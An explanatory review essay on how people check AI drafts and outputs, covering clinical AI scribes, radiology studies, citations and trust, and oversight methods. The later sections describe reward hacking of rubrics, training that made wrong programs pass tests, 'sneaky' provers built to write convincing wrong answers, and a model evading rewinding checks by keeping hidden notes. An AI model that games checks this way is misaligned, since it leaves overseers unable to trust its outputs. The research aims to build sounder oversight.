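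For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edit these notes. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's organ transplant recorded as the patient's. Twenty-five mentioned making the note more complete or more specific to their specialty, 25 mentioned billing and legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note shorter or more professional. These are counts of clinicians, not edits, so they don't show whether clinicians spend more effort on style than on accuracy.

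The billing edits suggest that clinicians sometimes focus their checks on what someone else will check. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded the weeks of physical therapy that insurers require before approving an operation. An oncologist described adding details about consent "just to be able to bill". Such edits can make the note more accurate, but clinicians have less reason to look for errors that affect neither payment nor liability.

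Some errors are also easier to recognise than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a cardiology clinic's AI scribe once turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", the Dutch for plant care. Another draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer treatment. Anyone reading a cardiology note would notice a mention of plant care, but the chemotherapy advice looks like an ordinary line. Only someone who knew that the cardiologist had given no such advice could recognise the mistake.

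### Planted errors in radiology

Some researchers plant errors in drafts to learn which ones remain after editing. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three radiology readers 20 chest scans. For each scan, a reader started from either a standard template that described everything as normal or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors.

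An experienced radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the final reports. Based on the averages, there were about 8 errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates. The drafts also reduced the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. These results are encouraging, but the study was far too small to rule out a substantial difference in accuracy in either direction. Acosta and colleagues did not break down the remaining errors by type. In a larger study by Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University, real AI drafts of X-ray reports sped up documentation while clinical quality held steady, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025).

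Experiments that give people a single suggestion instead of a draft have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The evidence was on the screen each time, so the radiologists who were misled either didn't examine it closely enough or didn't trust what they saw. A clinical AI tool might be wrong much less often, but radiologists might then be less vigilant.

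Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are checking AI drafts carefully. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The share of AI reports they accepted rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. Accepting a report meant approving it without revision, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The acceptance rate may have risen because the radiologists learned which differences from their own wording didn't matter, or because they became less careful.

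Reviewers also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-written and original reports. Only 20% of the corrections to the AI reports, and 15% of those to the original reports, came from more than one reviewer. A different radiologist would therefore have edited the same draft noticeably differently.

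Part of this disagreement may be about which errors matter. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors it considered clinically significant and asked four radiologists to find errors in the reports. The radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. In everyday work, a radiologist might see such an error and leave it in, and the edit history would look the same as if nobody had noticed. But some errors probably did go unnoticed. In reports with five to seven planted errors, the radiologists logged an average of only 4.2 errors per reading, although finding errors was their whole task.

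### What a draft leaves out

An omission is harder to find than a false statement because the draft contains nothing to check. Suppose a visit to the doctor produces 40 facts that belong in the note. The AI draft contains 37 statements, 36 true and one false, and leaves out the other four facts. A doctor who compares every statement with a perfect memory of the visit will find the false one but may still miss the four omissions. To find those, the doctor has to go through what happened in the visit and check whether the note includes it.

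To notice what a draft leaves out, people need something outside it to compare it with, such as a recording, a scan or a checklist. A checklist can prompt a doctor to look for allergies, but not for an unusual remark that turned out to matter. The programmers in the experiment had a fairly good list, because the task description stated every requirement. A reader of a stock-market briefing usually has nothing to compare it with. If the briefing leaves out a lawsuit against the company, every figure and citation in it can still be correct.

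A good note also leaves out most of the conversation, so the reviewer has to judge whether a missing fact was relevant. The AI scribe review *For the record* points out that deciding what a note can safely omit takes judgement, whereas a transcript only has to match what people said.

Omissions appear to be common in AI notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six scribes left out words or content at least once. The scribes in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* most often omitted psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms patients had reported.

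Doctors notice some of the omissions in AI drafts. Ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, and they reported missing information more often than hallucinations. They probably missed other omissions. Some of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed have learned that the AI scribe tends to leave out symptoms the patient denied having, so they routinely add those denials to the note.

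Jeong and colleagues' work suggests that clinicians often add facts the AI scribe never heard, so a fact missing from the draft isn't always the AI's mistake. To prevent such gaps, some clinicians now say what they see aloud, such as which arm has the rash when a patient points to it.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of omissions than of false statements, omissions will make up a larger share of the errors after editing than before. Experiments offer some support for the idea that people overlook what an AI leaves out. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie) reports that the median share of cancers readers found dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked less at these cases, so the AI's omissions seem to have affected where they looked. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall,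 2026) reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, so the test set exaggerated the problem.

Proofreading gives weaker evidence. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in human-written reports. Two groups of junior radiologists caught 52% and 53% of all the errors but only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. Some of these omissions should have been relatively easy to find, because a finding missing from a report's conclusion could still appear in its body. But the radiologists missed other kinds of error too. Both groups caught only 33% of miscellaneous errors, such as wrong dates and units.

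The design of a draft can make omissions less visible. Acosta and colleagues' software highlighted every passage that described an abnormality, to help readers review it. When the simulated AI missed an abnormality, nothing was highlighted, and the draft could keep the template's sentence saying the organ was normal. That sentence looks like a finding in an AI draft, whereas a radiologist who starts from the template alone knows that nobody has looked for abnormalities yet.

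*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that, in one large set of chest X-ray ratings, reviewers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' own. False findings were less common than missed abnormalities in both. A radiologist who edits an AI draft could catch some of its omissions but miss others, if both tend to overlook the same subtle signs.

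None of these studies of edited drafts sorted the surviving errors by how hard they were to check. Their categories, such as medication or diagnosis, each mix errors that are easy to check with errors that are hard to check. A wrong dose is easy to correct when the prescription is on the screen, but finding out whether the patient takes the drug may require a phone call. To test whether editing leaves errors mainly in the unchecked part, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors, including omissions, that vary in how hard they are to check, and then count how many of each kind remain when the reviewer signs the draft.

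## What a passed check does to trust

Someone who checks an AI draft also forms an opinion of the tool that wrote it, and that opinion affects how much they check next time. Suppose a tool gets 2% of checkable claims wrong and 20% of the others. A new user has no idea how accurate it is, so every error rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. (Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*.) With that starting point, a user who finds *k* errors in *n* checks should estimate an error rate of:

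(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The user checks 50 of the checkable claims and finds one error, so their estimated error rate is 2/52, or about 4%. That is slightly too high for checkable claims. But if the user applies it to a whole report with 120 checkable claims and 80 that can't be checked, they will expect about 3 errors among those 80, when there are actually 16.

Treating the two kinds of claim as completely separate doesn't work well either. The user has checked none of the other claims, so the formula gives them an error rate of 50%, which hardly anyone would believe. A sensible estimate is between 4% and 50%. It should be closer to 4% if the same causes produce both kinds of error, as with the careful and careless processes in the earlier example.

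### Citations that few people checked

A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant citations, found by searching the web for the answer's text, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was a small number whose web address appeared only when the participant hovered over it.

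Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that citations added 0.39 points, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. By their estimates, random citations add only 0.13 points after a 0.27-point penalty for randomness, and a gain that small could be chance. However, the penalty is doubtful. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%), and in the rest they couldn't tell random citations from relevant ones. When people did check random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, roughly 0.7 points below what the other figures imply for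 relevant citations. A drop of 0.7 in a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by only 0.07. Most of the 0.27-point penalty is therefore probably a chance difference between the two groups of people, and the best estimate is that an unchecked citation adds about 0.4 points, whether or not it is relevant.

The uncertainty is larger than the published figures indicate, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. If each person's ratings correlated at 0.3 with each other, the standard errors would nearly double. The effect of citations would still be just over two standard errors from zero.

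Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to. The check was also weak, because a web address doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. To find out what a passed check does to trust, researchers would have to assign some people to read the cited pages and others not to.

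Trust ratings may also miss effects on behaviour. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports ambiguous signs that a seal for formally verified software affected how people invested but not how much they said they trusted the software.

### Sources and explanations

In another experiment, participants could open the sources, which helped some of them reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. For every question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right.

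| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Wrong answers did well even on their own because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, even when Theta was wrong, so a participant who read them could find the error. Links to invented or irrelevant pages would not help readers find errors in this way.

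Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, though they chose the right answer more often than those who had links but did not open any (37% compared with 24%). People chose whether to check, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people opened more links. Links also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9), although most of those final answers were wrong too.

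Readers can also check whether an explanation contradicts itself. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. An explanation that passes this easy check may make a wrong answer more convincing. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may differ from the remaining nine in other ways.

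*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation alone. Participants read answers from three language models, now several years old, and estimated the chance that each was right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had given the right one a higher chance only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time.

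Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only about half the time. Someone who knew the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them too. The choice of questions does not explain why people were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, since both were tested on the same questions.

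Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. When the wording matched the model's own certainty, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy. But they were no better at choosing the right answer themselves, because most knew too little about the subjects.

### From one component to another

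Researchers who study automation distinguish two ways people react when one part of a system fails. With *component-specific trust*, they lose trust only in that part, while with *system-wide trust*, they lose trust in the other parts as well. For example, a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails might also stop trusting the car's automatic brakes.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people steer a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges, each with an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), they reported that people who had a perfectly reliable aid alongside an unreliable one tended to treat the two as a unit. It is less clear whether this holds for consumer products. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness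 design*, Lopez (2022) still considered it unresolved whether users judge each subsystem separately.

A passed check could lead people to trust a bad component because a good one passed. The concern in the drone experiment is the reverse, that a bad component makes people distrust a good one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested for both effects in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people use one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each of the ten questions in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

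Participants carried some of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks, and a user could reasonably expect a well-made system to be better at all of them.

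These figures suggest that people may generalise less than the user in the opening example, whose estimate of the tool's accuracy on checkable claims rose from 50% to 96%. If 30% to 43% of that increase carried over to the other claims, the user would expect them to be 64% to 70% accurate, below the true 80%. But participants in Biswas and colleagues' study knew when one task ended and another began. Carry-over may be stronger in a report, where a sales figure and its explanation can share a sentence.

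Feedback also slowly corrected Biswas and colleagues' participants when they expected too much. After each result, their estimates moved only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. Readers of a report get no such feedback on the claims they can't check. A direct test would vary the accuracy of the checkable claims, hold the accuracy of the uncheckable ones fixed, and measure how much people trust the uncheckable ones. No published experiment seems to have done this.

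*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) comes closer to the situation of someone reading a report, but the study is very small. Its 22 participants checked claims in data-based articles, both by hand and with an automatic tool. For 12 of them, trust grew when the two methods agreed and fell when they did not. On true claims that the data could settle, the tool and the participants nearly always reached the researchers' verdict. The data could not settle one claim, which participants recognised in three of their five verdicts and the tool never did. People could therefore come to trust the tool because its verdicts match theirs on easy claims, even though it fails on harder ones.

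People can also be systematically wrong about where a model will succeed. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise after seeing a model get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. This is probably because its successes encourage people to use it for questions it still gets wrong.

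### How passed checks can reduce checking

A low estimate of the error rate can make a useful check seem not worth the time. Suppose that checking one of the harder claims costs $10 in time and has a 50% chance of exposing an error if there is one, and that each error caught avoids $200 of harm. The check is worth making if the chance of an error is above 10%. At the true rate of 20%, it avoids $20 of harm on average, but a user who estimates the rate at 4% expects it to avoid only $4 and skips it.

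The user could reach this point after only nine easy checks. If none of them finds an error, the formula gives an estimate of 1/11, or 9%, which is too low to justify a hard check. With a 2% error rate, there is an 83% chance that nine easy checks find nothing, whereas nine hard checks would have had a 61% chance of finding at least one error. The user may keep making easy checks because they take little effort, but they provide no direct evidence about the harder claims, which is the only evidence that could correct the estimate.

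The loop is stronger if people count a claim as correct because they noticed nothing wrong with it. If the user adds the 80 unchecked claims to the 49 that passed, the estimate falls from 4% to 1.5%, which makes further checks look even less worthwhile. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides some evidence that people do something similar. Participants who noticed a flaw in an AI answer's reasoning reported much less trust in the model, but those who missed it trusted the model nearly as much as when the reasoning was sound. Omissions were the hardest flaws to detect.

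Some users say they have gone through this loop. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Others said they had checked at first but did so less as they came to trust the tool. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that this strategy fails when all the errors in an output are hard to spot.

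People may check less than they report. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users looked at or opened references less than 25% of the time on each of several chatbot platforms. Users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. They had used the tool too little to have built that trust through a long run of passed checks, so some people start out trusting enough to skip checks.

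Ding and colleagues looked for the loop in their experiment and did not find it. They expected people to check less over the ten questions, but the rate of checking showed no clear trend. People also did not trust later answers less after looking at a random citation. However, the experiment took a median of 17 minutes, and habits may take weeks to change.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates how trust and checking might affect each other over time. Adding feedback to the simulation raised its measure of overreliance from 0.303 to 0.513 and cut verification from 0.292 to 0.004. Verification also collapsed as simulated users paid more attention to what others did. In the settings tested for the effect of initial trust, users reached the same outcome whether they began with high or low trust. The simulation shows that a feedback loop between trust and checking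 is possible, but its numbers are not estimates of how real people behave.

### When visible errors cost too much trust

The same reasoning can make people trust a tool too little. Suppose a faulty program breaks 20% of a tool's links, while only 2% of the tool's other claims are wrong. A new user who checks 50 links and finds 10 broken would estimate an error rate of 11/52, or 21%. If the user applies that rate to the whole report, they may give up a tool whose other claims are nearly always right, or spend hours checking those claims for rare errors.

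Earlier research found that people often stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and that they judge algorithms more harshly than they judge human advisers. Errors that look easy to avoid may reduce trust the most. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites work by Madhavan and colleagues in which people underestimated the reliability of a detection system after it failed on images that seemed easy.

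A more recent experiment found a milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. Someone who expected the same success rate as before, and cared only about average winnings, would bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants actually bid 27, 24 and 21 cents on average.

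More errors lowered the bids by only 6 cents instead of 20. People undervalued the tool most when it had made only one mistake. They had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so some low bids may reflect doubts about their own ability. Errors on easy diagrams led to slightly lower bids than errors on hard ones (23 cents compared with 25), but the difference could be due to chance.

In everyday use, people often limit their distrust to the task that went wrong. In the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), one participant had given up language models entirely, while 22 others had stopped using them only for particular tasks. One of these had stopped using them to find research papers because they kept giving made-up answers. Participants could limit their distrust this way because they had noticed the failures. The user in the opening example has checked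 only the easy claims, and so has seen nothing that would show which tasks to distrust.

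## Designing checks that protect the unchecked part

More checking doesn't protect the unchecked part if the extra effort goes to claims people could already check. Researchers have instead tried changing what a model learns from a check, how it writes its answers, and how people review them.

### Dropping criteria at random

When a model trains on rubric scores, the same criteria usually count at every step. Many are general, such as "well-organized", and recur across prompts, so a model can learn to meet such a criterion by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make these shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step.

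Criterion *k* in a rubric has a weight *wₖ*, and a judge sets *sₖ* to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. At each step, a random *mask* sets *mₖ* to 1 for the criteria that count and to 0 for the others. The reward is:

reward = Σ *mₖwₖsₖ* / Σ *mₖwₖ*

All answers to a prompt share one mask because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and the mask keeps three. Answer A meets the first five criteria, and answer B meets only the first three. With separate masks, A might be scored on the last three criteria and get 2/3, while B is scored on the first three and gets 1. With a shared mask, B can tie with A but never score higher than it.

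If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, a shortcut still earns reward on average, because the average reward from every criterion falls by half. But the reward is less steady when it depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers would each lead their group by 4 points with every criterion counted, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With dropout, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is always either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A noisier reward slows learning, so the model should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

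They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with a cheap AI model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters) on the ResearchQA set of science questions.

| Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Fall from best score by step 600 |
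|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The weaker judge's scores would not have shown the difference, because they averaged about 87 both without dropout and with half the criteria dropped. All three runs peaked near step 200, so a developer who could occasionally run the stronger judge would have done better to stop there, even without dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who have no way to tell when to stop training.

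The gains on medical questions were smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1 for the largest model, and could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, with a 4-billion-parameter model and half the criteria dropped. These runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is more than twice the 3.1-point gap between the two dropout runs, but it comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

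Rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which raised the ResearchQA score by another 1.5 points.

Dropout cannot protect a quality that no criterion covers. If no criterion checks whether a briefing's causal explanation is right, the explanation does not affect the reward under any mask. The test questions had their own rubrics, so dropout did preserve some qualities that the training rubrics had not listed word for word. Dropout also leaves the balance of a rubric about the same on average, so it would not correct the low weight on avoiding errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics.

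### Learning only from failures

Unlike Rubric Dropout, *Negative-only policy optimization* (NOPO), which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, does not reward an answer for passing. This is because tests can prove a program wrong but not right. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training makes the failed ones less likely.

Making one answer less likely makes others more likely. If all 16 answers in a group fail, the check gives no sign of where better answers might be, and training could move the model from one kind of failure to another. NOPO therefore multiplies the pressure on each failed answer by the share of the group that passed. If 12 answers fail and 4 pass, each failure counts for a quarter, for a total of 3. If 8 fail and 8 pass, each failure counts for a half, for a total of 4. If all 16 fail, the total is zero.

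The loss for one failed answer is:

(2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p₀*)^β)

Here *p* is the answer's current probability, *p₀* is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The pressure on an answer weakens as *p* falls below *p₀*, which keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, the pressure halves once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely than it was originally. That is a modest change for a long program, whose probability is the product of thousands of token probabilities.

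Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO, which rewards passes. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems from CodeContests, given one or more tries at each. Training used about two public tests per problem, and the final grading used a fuller set.

| | One try | At least one success in 16 tries | At least one success in 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
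| After GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| After NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

A user who takes the model's first answer is much better off with GRPO. NOPO trains the model to find correct solutions to more problems, but someone has to pick them out from the wrong ones. That requires a fuller check than the public tests, and NOPO is meant for cases where nobody has one. After NOPO, 16.6% of the programs that passed the public tests were still wrong, down from 20.7% before training.

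GRPO raised that share, although it also made the model's programs correct more often. Both can be true only if wrong programs became more likely to pass the public tests. The tests missed about 9% of wrong programs before training and, given the other figures, must have missed at least 15% after GRPO. This is direct evidence of an adaptation effect, but it comes from one training run, and the model was graded on the same problems it trained on. On three other sets of programming problems, GRPO barely changed the average success rate in 16 tries (from 23.7% to 23.3%), while NOPO raised it to 29.5%.

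NOPO needs a check that catches many errors. In mathematics, where each model checked its own solutions and missed about 90% of the wrong ones, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with one model and about 0.5 points lower with the other. An answer whose errors are all in the unchecked part never fails the check, so NOPO never discourages it. It can become more likely, along with the correct answers, when training makes failed answers less likely.

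### Training a model to write checkable answers

Other designs change the output so that a weak checker can test more of it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training models with a *prover-verifier game*, in which one model, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, of an answer. The prover is powerful and argues for its answer whether or not the answer is right, so the verifier learns to rely only on what it can confirm.

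At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to school mathematics. Their training ran in rounds:

1. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
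3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, joined the training data for the next verifier.

To test whether people could check the results, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became harder to judge, and late in training many were unintelligible. After the game, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as well as those from the original model. The answers were more accurate than the original model's but less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts that gap at about 60% to 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

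Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver works out the problem, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary game. The ordinary model may have scored so low partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, so 43% of the answers were still wrong. The method is useful only if readers can now tell which answers are wrong, and Kim and Lee did not test it on people.

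Both experiments needed problems with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for the causal explanations in a briefing, so a developer would have to train the model on other subjects and hope that it would also write checkable arguments in briefings.

The verifier also has to understand the subject well enough to judge the answer. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one AI model questions another about its answer over several rounds. The method worked well on chemistry and physics questions that the verifier understood. Near the limit of its competence, a verifier may reject sound answers or miss flawed arguments. People make such mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on verifying AI outputs either uses the verifier for training or assumes it makes no mistakes.

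### Proofs that a few random reads can check

If one line of a 1,000-line proof is wrong, a reader who checks 10 random lines has a 1% chance of finding it. Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically checkable proofs*, explains that random checks work far better if the author rewrites the proof in a longer, *probabilistically checkable* form, in which a false claim causes inconsistencies in many places. The reader then checks a small, fixed number of places at random, however long the proof is, and will very probably find an inconsistency if the claim is false.

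The rewriting relies on codes that spread information out. Suppose part of a proof consists of ten numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 9 or less takes those values at the points 1 to 10, and the author replaces the ten numbers with that polynomial's values at 1,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 9 points, so changing even one of the ten numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 values. Someone who compared the two versions at one random point would have at least a 99% chance of noticing the change. A full construction also includes random tests of whether the values come from such a polynomial and whether the encoded proof follows the rules of logic.

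This kind of check would prevent the selection effect among drafts, because it leaves no unchecked part of a proof where errors could remain.

The method needs a precise claim and an exact rule for what counts as a valid step. A wrong revenue figure can be encoded as easily as a right one, so encoding alone doesn't expose a falsehood. The random reads detect violations of formal rules, which most prose doesn't have. For example, no formal rule determines whether "revenue rose because the company cut its prices" follows from the sales data. As with Lean proofs, somebody also has to check that the formal claim is the intended one.

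### Spot checks of work that depends on judgement

Many AI tasks mix calculation with things that have no formal description, such as human judgements or web pages. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies when a checker can verify such work without redoing it. No method works for every task, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. But a few random checks are enough if the task is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same when a small share of the judgements change.

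Suppose an AI system combines 1,000 judgements into a recommendation that would stay the same if any 5% of them changed. If the system combined them correctly and the recommendation is still wrong, more than 50 of the judgements must be wrong. An expert who checks 60 at random then has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Chen and colleagues' methods also make the system prove that it combined the judgements correctly. Random checks work less well for a contract, because one ruinous clause among 1,000 can make the contract bad, and 60 checks have only a 6% chance of finding it.

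Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a mistake that most people make.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made such checks more efficient by rewinding the AI model. The checker saves the model's state just after the model has worked out its claims, then restores that state before each question. The model then can't adjust one reply to fit the others, unless it can keep notes somewhere that the checker does not reset.

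They tested the method on calculations that consulted an image classifier, a stand-in for a judge, up to 67 million times. The checker repeated a median of about 76 of those consultations, with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. If the repeated consultations were a simple random sample, they could give that much certainty only if the calculation tolerated about 30% wrong answers, and few reports could tolerate that many. Because the classifier was so fast, checking saved time over redoing the calculation only above about seven million consultations. With human judges, who take minutes instead of microseconds, checking would save time at far fewer consultations.

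Debate between two AI models is another way to find the place that needs checking. Suppose the models disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation. One states the value at the halfway point, and the other says which half it disputes. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single step, and a person has to check only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a related method can verify long calculations with a fixed amount of human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge has to read only a few places in the debate, and the number grows very slowly with the size of the problem.

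These results assume that one of the models argues for the truth. If both make the same mistake, neither will point it out. Chen and colleagues also note that a dishonest model can build an argument whose flaw is very hard for its opponent to find.

### Planting known errors

None of these designs measures how many errors an organisation's reviewers miss. The organisation can estimate this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

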